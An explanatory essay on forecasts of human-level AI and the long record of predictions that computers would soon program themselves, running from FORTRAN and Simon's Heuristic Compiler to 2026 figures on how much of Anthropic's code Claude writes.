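# Timelines for Human-Level AI and the Record of Predictions That Machines Would Soon Program Themselves

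## What counts as human-level AI and as a machine that programs itself

A timeline for human-level AI is a forecast of when machines will be able to do virtually every cognitive task at least as well as a human. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and since the 1940s they have also made the narrower forecast that computers would soon write their own programs. For some sixty years, both kinds of forecast repeatedly proved too early. In a typical lecture in 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted extreme changes within about ten years. About sixty years later, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) observed, the world was still some distance from the future they had predicted.

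The smaller prediction has since largely come true at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing that TecStudio reported in *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying in January that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, 2026).

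For about seventy years people have wrongly predicted that human-level AI was ten or fifteen years away, and the same forecast made today is still open. The related prediction, that machines would soon program themselves, was also wrong until recently. How much either fact should count in judging today's forecast depends on what the terms mean, and people have used both "human-level AI" and "a machine that programs itself" for several quite different things.

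### Human-level AI

The definition above leaves open whether the machine has to beat an average person or the best one, and at what price. Some authors also count physical work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means much the same thing, though authors who use the term tend to give their own definition.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at top AI venues. The researchers estimated when two milestones would be feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt the technology. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while "full automation of labor" meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined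 forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

This gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks can do all the jobs, or very nearly all. Grace and colleagues found it surprising and did not know what caused it. The wording alone may explain it, but they point to two other differences between the questions. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people answering about occupations had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work could plausibly lead someone to give a later date. The every-task date had moved 13 years closer since the previous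 survey in 2022, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, but that shift is only about a fifth of the gap between the task and occupation dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a narrower and much more exact definition, which excludes physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel expected this by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) by 2047, both assuming that it happens this century. The experts' date is later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues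 got from a question about all tasks, although excluding physical work should make the date earlier. The two groups contain different people who answered different questions, so the headline years are hardly comparable.

Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement, however. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* collects the company's descriptions of the term: a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, can work alone for days or weeks, and has enough computing power to run millions of copies. In most respects this definition is more demanding than the institute's, yet Anthropic's date is more than twenty years earlier than the median expert's.

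### Timelines as probability distributions

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A proper timeline gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year, and the median date is the year when that probability reaches 50%. Two forecasters could both name 2046 as their median date but give different probabilities for earlier and later years.

| Human-level AI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
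|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1% | 15% |
| 2036 | 5% | 30% |
| 2046 | 50% | 50% |
| 2056 | 95% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 80% |

Forecaster A expects human-level AI in about twenty years, by a fairly well-understood route. Forecaster B thinks it could come soon if present methods are enough, but could take a very long time if they are not. A government deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI by 2036 would get a probability of one in twenty from A and nearly one in three from B, even though a newspaper would report that the two agree.

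Real surveys produce curves of this kind. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, and then averaged everyone's curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of the every-task milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It is wide partly because individual respondents were uncertain and partly because they disagreed with each other.

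The curve also depends on the form of the question. Some respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years for each. Their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. Others received fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of reaching the same milestone within each. Their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the doubling came from the form of the question.

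Forecast dates are also easily quoted without their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. Multiplying a panel's medians is a rough method, but the correction clearly makes the date later. The chance of AGI within thirteen years is still about one in five, so the forecast does not rule out AGI arriving soon.

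### Four meanings of self-programming

"Automatic programming" is the old name for having a computer produce programs from a description. Its meaning changed from decade to decade, and the meanings differ most clearly in how much work they leave to the person.

In the most modest sense, a machine programs itself by translating. A person works out the method step by step and writes it as a formula or in another formal notation, and the computer converts that into the instructions its processor runs. Compilers, the programs that do this, have existed since the 1950s.

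A more ambitious meaning is producing a program from a plain description of what it should do, which leaves the machine to find the method. The survey by Grace and colleagues included such a task, building an entire payment-processing website from scratch. By December 2026 AI does this for a very wide range of programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's internal data up to mid-2026, reports that engineers can give Claude an underspecified problem and need to supply only the goal. It is still unclear how much expertise the person giving the description needs, which is one reason Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool Claude Code, from some 235,000 people.

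Another stage is AI writing most of the code in real projects under human direction. A real project has a large existing body of code, live systems that break, and colleagues who must be able to build on the result. People still choose what to make, and they review the code. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. That work would normally take two or three days. AI has reached this stage at Anthropic and, according to OpenAI's engineers, at OpenAI. Some forecasters prefer a stricter milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI's help with coding.

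The most ambitious meaning is a system that designs and builds its own successor with no person directing it, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. As of December 2026, no AI has done this. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" and explained that Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at judging which goals were worth pursuing. The gap has been closing quickly. In September 2026, the company proposed regular public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of AI research that AI itself performs. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in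 February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

News reports sometimes apply the term to a lower bar. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which TecStudio describes as the point where AI either replaces the company's whole research workforce at competitive cost or helps to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. A company could meet the doubling condition with people still in charge. In early November Anthropic said that none of its models had crossed this threshold but that the company might reach it soon, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Outsiders will find this hard to check. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of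 the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Depending on what is meant, the prediction that computers would program themselves came true in the 1950s, in the 2020s, or not yet. Anyone counting failed predictions has to know what each author meant. A writer who meant compilers was right, and it would be unfair to count that as a failed early prediction of plain-language programming.

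### Scoring a forecast

The prediction "Machines will soon match us" can never be proved false, because it has no deadline and no test. To score a forecast, one needs a probability, a deadline, and a question that people would resolve the same way even if they disagreed about the forecast.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried in late 2025 to supply all of these for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI. It inferred from the company's descriptions that such a system would have to be able to automate AI research fully or almost fully, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI systems plainly cannot do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic had sometimes written "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%, and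 sometimes "could", which might mean 25%. Redwood Research settled on about 50% as a fair reading and gave its own estimate as about 6%.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, the 50% forecast scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, and the 6% forecast scores (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0036. If it has arrived, the 50% forecast scores 0.25 again, and the 6% forecast scores (0.06 − 1)² = 0.8836. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

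An event with a true probability of 50% fails to happen half the time, so a miss in July 2027 would not by itself discredit a forecaster who said 50%. Redwood Research makes this point against its own side of the argument. A better test is calibration, or whether, over many forecasts, the things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But even a well-calibrated forecast can be useless. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

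Human-level AI is a single event that may be decades away, so nobody can build up a calibration record on it directly. Researchers can instead score the same people, or the same methods, on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, also asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Skill at questions like that may not carry over to a forecast fifteen years out.

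### Three views of the record

People disagree about how the long record of missed dates should affect the probabilities given today. Some see the misses as evidence about this whole kind of forecast, and think anyone who now names a near date should be less confident because of them. Others think the old dates were guesses based on little measurement, so forecasts that extend measured trends in what AI can do deserve more trust than the record suggests. A third group thinks neither the old failures nor the new trends can establish a date, and that the only defensible forecast spreads its probability widely, from the next few years to late in the century or beyond.

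## Predictions from 1945 to 2020 that machines would soon program themselves

The idea that a machine could produce its own instructions is older than the electronic computer. On July 9, 1836, the English inventor Charles Babbage noted that the punched cards controlling his calculating engine might be able to make it punch more cards. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) cites the note as an early recognition that machines can write programs. Babbage called the idea "very indistinct", and he never finished the engine.

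### What a compiler takes over

Alan Turing's 1945 design for the Automatic Computing Engine, reprinted in a volume of papers by Turing and Woodger, applied the idea to a machine that could be built. Turing expected that writing programs need never become drudgery, because people could hand any purely mechanical part of the work to the machine itself. Grace Hopper, who programmed some of the first American computers, went further in her 1952 paper "The Education of a Computer". Programmers kept reusing the same pieces of code, so she proposed that the computer fetch the pieces from a library and join them up, which would let the programmer go back to being a mathematician. Neither Turing nor Hopper set a deadline, and both left it to people to decide what the machine should compute.

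The early languages were very limited. Knuth and Trabb Pardo wrote the same small program in about twenty of them to compare them. The program reads eleven numbers, applies a formula to each and prints the results in reverse order. Most of the languages could not handle it without changes.

In November 1954, a team at IBM led by John Backus circulated a specification for FORTRAN, a system for translating formulas into machine instructions. The team expected FORTRAN to virtually eliminate coding and debugging, and to let customers solve problems for less than half the cost. "Coding" then meant the fairly clerical job of writing out a finished method as instructions for a particular machine.

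One of Backus's own examples shows how much of the work FORTRAN took over. To find a root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0, the programmer writes a single line, in which `SQRTF` means the square root and `**2` means "squared":

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The FORTRAN translator generates from this line the instructions that fetch the three numbers, carry out the operations in the right order and store the intermediate results. It computes B/2 only once, although it appears twice in the line, and it squares by multiplying, which is quicker than a general routine for powers. But the translator contains nothing about quadratic equations. A person has to know that this formula solves one, choose between the two roots, and decide what should happen if A is zero or if the quantity under the square root is negative. If that person mistakenly types a plus sign in front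 of `A*C`, the translator will correctly translate the wrong formula.

FORTRAN came close to delivering the promised cost savings. IBM released it in April 1957, and about a year and a half later Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* that it had cut the cost of programming and debugging to roughly a quarter. Those two activities had usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. If nothing else changed, the total cost therefore fell to about 44% to 63% of what it had been. The finished programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. FORTRAN fell further short of the promise about debugging, which programmers still had to do.

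Backus also estimated that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for some sixty sites that used the IBM 704, the computer his team had written it for. So by 1958, computers at these sites were writing most of what programmers had called "code" at the start of the decade. Programmers were still needed to write the formulas that FORTRAN turned into instructions, and people came to call those formulas code.

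Backus expected the process to go further. He held that devising an efficient program for a stated task "may be taken to require thinking", and that progress in mechanizing thought would let users request programs more and more easily and briefly, though he gave no date for this.

Much of the optimism of the 1950s rested on a belief that programming was hard only because the machines were inadequate. According to an editor's note to Benington's *Production of Large Computer Programs*, the people who built the software for SAGE, the American air-defense system, at first believed their own myths, including that software is easy to write. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Edsger Dijkstra recalled the "naive expectation" that programming would stop being a problem once more powerful machines arrived. When they arrived, people used them to attempt much larger programs.

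### Herbert Simon's deadline

Earlier predictions gave no date, but in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Herbert Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function of an organization. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reproduces the passage. Those functions include programming, which Simon also discussed specifically. He thought programmers were more likely to die out as an occupation than to become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes and disputes this remark in *Learn the Language of Software*.

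Simon's claim about organizations concerned only what machines would be able to do. He thought economics would settle how people used them. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A company would then do best to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster than both. For this reason, Langlois thinks the essay has held up remarkably well as a guide to how people and machines would divide the work. But Simon's prediction for 1985 failed even as a claim about capability, because no machine that year could have taken over a company's programming at any price.

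Simon's own Heuristic Compiler of 1961 was apparently the first system with even simple abilities in automatic programming, according to the online biography *Herbert A. Simon*. It used a method he and Newell called means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it.

One of Simon's examples was a routine that sets a signal to "minus". The person specifies that a certain memory cell holds some symbol before the routine runs and must hold the symbol for minus afterwards. The Heuristic Compiler classifies the difference as a replacement and selects REPLACE, an operator that removes such differences. REPLACE works only if the new symbol is already in a particular cell, so getting it there becomes a smaller problem, which a second operator, LOAD, solves. The finished program consists of a LOAD instruction, a REPLACE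 instruction and an end marker.

This part of the system had no knowledge of programming beyond those two operators. Another part could build a routine by adapting an existing one, but only if someone had already compiled a routine that used the same process. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, got the Heuristic Compiler running again from a 1961 printout and reproduced Simon's published examples. The signal routine failed at first. The printout held two kinds of description for it, and the program always tried the kind that Simon thought easier, which in this case did not work. The program could not go back and try the other, so the researchers had to delete the unhelpful description by hand.

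Simon had wanted to learn from the system what kind of task programming was, and had never offered it as a practical tool. In March 1984, a year before his deadline, he told a software engineering conference that the systems people had built along these lines were "almost toy systems". He recommended starting with interactive tools and gradually changing how the thinking was divided between the person and the computer.

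Other demonstrations from the 1960s were just as small. *Designing an Artificial Student* (Hormann, 1964) described Gaku, a learning system with separate mechanisms for programming, planning and induction. Hormann showed it solving harder and harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Improving with practice on this puzzle was a real achievement in 1964, but it was weak evidence that such a system would go on to write payroll programs. One short rule solves the puzzle at every size: move all the discs but the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. Few programs that a business needs have such a simple structure.

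### Programming in English

COBOL, the business language that a committee designed in 1959 and 1960, reflected a different hope, that notation was the obstacle to programming. According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a history of these predictions by a computer science teacher, the committee wanted more people to be able to program. It built the language from English words and designed it for inexperienced programmers, even if that made it somewhat less powerful. A COBOL instruction might read MOVE amount TO total.

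Some people hoped for much more than the committee did. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) of a book on the history of programmers describes two hopes for languages like this. One was that managers would be able to understand programs and replace expensive programmers with cheaper ones. The other was that skilled programmers would use the languages to end the chronic trouble with late and faulty software. The reviewer was not surprised that no language met both expectations, since they were inconsistent.

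More people did learn to write programs, but managers generally did not, because being able to read a line like MOVE amount TO total did not help them decide whether the amount should include tax, or what to do when a customer returned half the order.

The British statistician I. J. Good made a more careful forecast that has held up far better. It gave readers a condition to watch for instead of a year. Good (1962) thought that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both would need a deep analysis of meaning. He suspected that clever programming might not be enough and that it might take machines with something biological about them. Translation and programming in ordinary language arrived together about sixty years later, in large neural networks trained on text.

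### Programs from proofs

Simon had pointed out that a system for proving theorems can be seen as a system for writing programs. From 1969, Cordell Green, and then Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, developed this idea into a method called program synthesis. The method was attractive because a program derived from a valid proof is certain to meet its specification.

To produce a sorting program, for example, a person writes the specification as a logical statement: for every list *x* there is a list *y* that is in order and contains exactly the same items as *x*. The computer then searches for a proof. If the proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to obtain *y* and not merely that *y* exists, the computer can turn its steps into a sorting program. A proof by cases becomes a branch in the program, and a proof by induction becomes a loop or a routine that calls itself.

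The trouble is finding the proof, because many rules may apply at each step and most of them lead nowhere. If ten rules apply at every step and the proof needs twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. Good rules of thumb reduce the number of sequences, but each additional step still multiplies it, so a method that handles a ten-line program may be hopeless for a hundred-line one. Loops add to the difficulty because their proofs use induction, which often depends on first guessing a suitable intermediate statement. James Lighthill, whose 1973 report led the British government to end most academic funding for AI, put much of the blame for the field's disappointing results on this explosion.

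Even with a faster computer, someone would still have had to write the specification. If a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order but omits the requirement that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list is always in order. That mistake is easy to spot. But the full specification for a payroll system has to cover every tax rule, overtime agreement and special case, and writing all of that in logic without an error could easily be as much work as writing the program.

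### The decade of no more programmers

By the early 1980s the prediction appeared in book titles and product names. James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1981, with fourth-generation languages in mind. In these, a user describes the report or data wanted and the system works out the procedure. The same year, a small British company released The Last One, a program that generated BASIC code from the menu options a user picked. Its creator chose the name because, supposedly, nobody would need to write another program after it.

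Martin was partly right. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* lists the database language SQL, spreadsheets and report builders as results of the fourth-generation languages. All of them let people do without a programmer for jobs that used to need one. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's largest operating system, made much the same observation in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He explained that the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a customized payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office computer could not, and changed the company's payroll procedure to suit an off-the-shelf program. Many people were using computers every day without writing a program. None of this reduced the demand for programmers, who had plenty of other software to write.

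In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason in logic and converse in something close to ordinary language. Part of the appeal was that users would state their problems and leave more of the programming to the machine. The project cost about ¥57 billion (some $320 million). It failed commercially, as ordinary American hardware overtook its specialized machines before the ten years were up.

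In the United States, Cordell Green and four colleagues proposed a more gradual plan in a 1983 report for the Air Force. Their Knowledge-Based Software Assistant would help at every stage of a software project. People would maintain the formal specification instead of the code, and the system would help turn the specification into a program and record the decisions made along the way. Green's group set short-term, medium-term and long-term goals and did not promise full automation at the start. The research program that followed produced prototypes, but they did not change how most people wrote software.

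On September 4, 1987, the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". A specialist, Ezra Ben-Kochav, told the paper that application generators and artificial-intelligence languages were cutting development times in half. He also said that fewer American students were choosing computer science because demand for people in the field was falling.

### An apprentice that knew a few dozen tricks

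Charles Rich, Richard Waters and their colleagues at MIT, by contrast, correctly expected that it would be a long time before a machine could fully duplicate an expert programmer. In their Programmer's Apprentice project, which began in the mid-1970s, they therefore set out to build an assistant that would handle routine details while the programmer made the design decisions.

The group's central idea was that experienced programmers rarely start from nothing. They recognize and combine familiar patterns, which the group called clichés, such as searching through a list or improving a guess until it is good enough. Each cliché was a program fragment with fixed parts and labeled gaps. The group's working prototype, KBEmacs, kept a library of them. The user named a cliché and filled in its gaps with commands in stylized English, and KBEmacs wrote the code.

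To get a square-root program, for example, the user asked for successive approximation and specified that the program should start with a guess of 1, repeatedly average the guess with the number divided by the guess, and stop when the square of the guess is within 0.0001 of the number. When Shrager and colleagues got KBEmacs running again in 2026, it generated the same program as in a 1984 test. For the square root of 2, the program returned 1.4142157, which is correct to five decimal places.

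The same program is badly wrong for very small numbers. Given one millionth, whose square root is 0.001, it stops at about 0.0079, nearly eight times too high, because the square of that guess is already within 0.0001 of the target. KBEmacs did what the user asked, but the user needed to know that a fixed tolerance doesn't work for all inputs, and the library contained nothing about that. In this case the user also chose the method, the starting guess and the rule for improving it, so KBEmacs mostly wrote out the user's design correctly.

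Waters wrote that KBEmacs had only a few dozen clichés and that a practical tool would need many hundreds. Well over half of the group's effort had gone into translating between program text and the internal diagrams the system operated on. In December 1984, the group ran its own test of six command sequences, and three failed. Waters reported that the group had "mothballed" the system after learning what it could from it.

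### Explanations from the 1980s

After some thirty years of attempts, several computer scientists tried to explain why the prediction kept failing. David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, had been on a panel advising the US Defense Department on the computing needed for a missile shield. He resigned in 1985, and *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his technical reasons, including doubts that automatic programming could rescue the project. Brooks quotes him as saying that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas argued that in most cases the person still has to specify the method of solution and not just the problem.

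That describes FORTRAN exactly. It applies less well to program synthesis, where the user did specify only the problem, but the method worked only for very small problems.

Brooks's own explanation divides programming into essential and accidental work. Essential work is figuring out what the software must do and how its many concepts fit together. Accidental work is expressing the result in a programming language and getting it to run. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the total time, a tool that eliminates it speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold speedup requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time. If so, *a* was below one half, and even a tool that eliminated all accidental work could not double a programmer's output.

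From this he concluded that no single development would improve productivity tenfold within ten years, and he was right. He credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain, but that gain came from removing accidental difficulties, which could be done only once. He thought the hard thing about building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

Brooks knew of exceptions, such as systems that could generate a program for sorting or for solving differential equations directly from a description of the problem. In these areas, a few parameters describe each problem, many solution methods are known, and long analysis has produced explicit rules for choosing among them. Ordinary software has none of these advantages, and Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how the technique could extend to it.

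The weak point in Brooks's argument is how much it assumes about the tool. The limit of 1/(1 − *a*) holds for a machine that only writes down designs people have already worked out. A machine that also designs and tests the software reduces the essential work too, so the formula no longer limits the gain. In 1986 no such machine existed and there was no obvious way to build one, so the assumption was reasonable. But Brooks also wrote that building software would always be hard, a much stronger claim than his ten-year forecast needed.

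In their 1988 article "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects", Rich and Waters observed that the popular idea of automatic programming combines three wishes: the user needs to know nothing about programming, the system works for any kind of software, and it needs no help along the way. They thought that nobody could yet build a system with all three properties, but that giving up one made useful work possible. A compiler requires users who can program, a generator of sorting programs handles only one kind of software, and the Apprentice needed human help. People could announce success so often without the prediction coming true because each announcement tended to concern a system with two of the properties, while the public believed it had all three. Rich and Waters also regarded it as a myth that a user's requirements could ever be complete.

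### A forecast that was too slow

In October 2004, Max Goff predicted in *The Extinction of the Programming Species* that programmers would become as extinct as the blacksmith "in relatively short order". Goff attributed this to the evolution of work rather than to outsourcing, the popular explanation that year.

Four researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave a longer timeline in *Will humans even write code in 2040 and what would that mean* (Billings, McCaskey et al., 2017), predicting that machines would write most of their own code by 2040. They imagined one researcher asking another how hot a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes. The colleague fills in the unstated assumptions, recognizes that the heat equation gives the answer, and writes the code. Billings and colleagues saw no reason the colleague had to be human.

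They argued that the main ingredients already existed and only needed combining. Experimental systems such as DeepCoder used machine learning to write small programs. Commercial tools generated large amounts of standard code from a model of the data. Scientific libraries were becoming so uniform that a user needed to understand the problem, not the library. They also saw a growing need for machines to write code, because computers were coming to contain many kinds of processor and people would struggle to write efficient code for each. They thought adoption would be quick because users would have no new language to learn.

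At Anthropic, where AI wrote more than 90% of the code by September 2026, the forecast came true at least fourteen years early. An early arrival does not contradict "by 2040", and no one has measured the share for all the world's software. But people who expect something within two or three years do not usually say that it will happen by a date 23 years away. The same paper compared machine-written code in 2040 to self-driving cars "in the next couple of years", so it was too optimistic about cars and too pessimistic about code. Its list of the technologies needed was roughly right and included machine learning and natural language processing, but it could not have predicted how soon a single kind of system, the language model, would combine them.

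### What the failures have in common

Nearly all of these cases involve the problem of specification. A description exact enough for a machine to follow without further questions can be as long and error-prone as a program. Brooks thought it was a worse problem that "the client does not know what he wants". He held that nobody can completely specify a modern software product before building and trying some versions of it. If he was right, a system that takes in a specification and delivers a finished program is the wrong design, however capable it is, because the user has to see something running before the specification can be finished. His remedy was to build quick prototypes and revise them. A machine that replaced programmers would need to make such prototypes with little effort and respond to complaints about them, and until the 2020s none could do so for ordinary software.

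The successes were also too small to support the forecasts based on them. Simon's system had two operators and the MIT system a few dozen clichés, all entered by hand. Both groups correctly saw that programming depends on a large store of known solutions, but neither could collect one at scale. As Shrager and colleagues observe, a language model can be loosely described as a vast library of clichés learned from existing code. They revived the two old programs largely with Claude, using about six hours of machine time. The failures of the 1960s and 1980s therefore look more like the result of lacking such a library than proof of a permanent barrier, although no one in 1985 could have said when such a library would become available.

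The record also looks worse than it is because people stopped calling each part of the work "automatic programming" once it succeeded. By the time Brooks wrote in 1986, the term no longer covered compilers.

Few of the forecasts had both a clear test and a deadline, and those that did had mixed results. Simon missed his 1985 deadline, and the Fifth Generation project missed its 1992 deadline. Brooks's ten-year forecast held, while Billings and colleagues were too cautious. The many others who announced the end of programming gave no date or said only that it would be soon, so their predictions are better evidence of the mood of the time than of forecasting skill. The five or so forecasts that can be scored are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and they were chosen partly because they are famous.

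Employment figures also test the claim that programming would disappear as an occupation. In 1945 there were no computer programmers. By 1967, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger's *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, industry observers counted at least 100,000 in the United States and warned that the country needed 50,000 more immediately. Complaints of a shortage lasted for decades. Ensmenger and Aspray collected sources ranging from a 1961 article on the "gap in programming support" to a 1997 Commerce Department report on the shortage of information technology workers.

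Later official US statistics distinguish computer programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who also work out what to build. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* gives about 700,000 full-time employees in each group in 2000, and 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers in 2019. The number of programmers therefore fell by almost 40% before AI could write much useful code, while the combined total grew by about half. For 2024 the same history gives 121,200 programming jobs, the lowest level since 1980, and about 1.7 million developers, but these numbers appear to come from a different count, so they are not good evidence that programming jobs collapsed after 2019.

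The growth in the number of programmers refutes both Simon's expectation that the occupation would die out and Maariv's headline. It is much weaker evidence about what machines could do. FORTRAN cut the cost of programming to about a quarter of what it had been, but the number of programmers rose because cheaper software made many more programs worth writing.

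## How much programming AI does in 2026, and how the predictions of 2023 to 2025 fared

Most of the old predictions were too vague to score, but in March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one with a number and a deadline. Asked what AI would do to jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave the example of programming. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

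Amodei hedged the second half of his prediction with "we may be", which commits him to much less than the first half does, so only the first half is definite enough to score. Some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI are similarly hedged with "could". People often quote the second half as if it were as firm as the first, a mistake that Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* corrected in October 2025.

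Even the first half of the prediction is ambiguous, because "the code" could mean all the code that anyone writes or only the code at Anthropic. The broad reading is the natural one, since Amodei was talking about programming in general. He later defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Redwood Research graded it on Anthropic alone, which it called the charitable interpretation.

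### The share at Anthropic

The prediction's window ran from June to September 2025. In September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that met the prediction only at its top end. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, though not uniformly, but news outlets reported his first answer.

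Redwood Research estimated that AI actually wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code that programmers have accepted into a codebase that colleagues use or that the company may deploy. The estimate was rough because it relied on Amodei's remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every script that somebody ran once and threw away would have brought the company's share closer to 90% than to 50%, but few people include such scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer writes.

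Redwood Research suggested reading Amodei's words as a 65% chance that AI would reach the mark within six months. If the predicted event doesn't happen, a 65% forecast gets a worse Brier score (0.42) than a 50% forecast (0.25). Redwood Research thought its own forecast would have given a miss somewhat more than a 70% chance, a little over twice the 35% implied by Amodei's. But it had not published that forecast beforehand, so this is a judgment made with hindsight.

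In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, made a stronger claim than Amodei. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny had not written code by hand for more than two months, and that he put the share of code written by AI across the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90%. AI wrote about 90% of the code on Cherny's own team, so he may have been generalizing from the people around him.

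Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This count is conservative because the tracking system misses some of Claude's lines. The remainder also includes code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20% by hand. Anthropic's leaders had been giving a figure of 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

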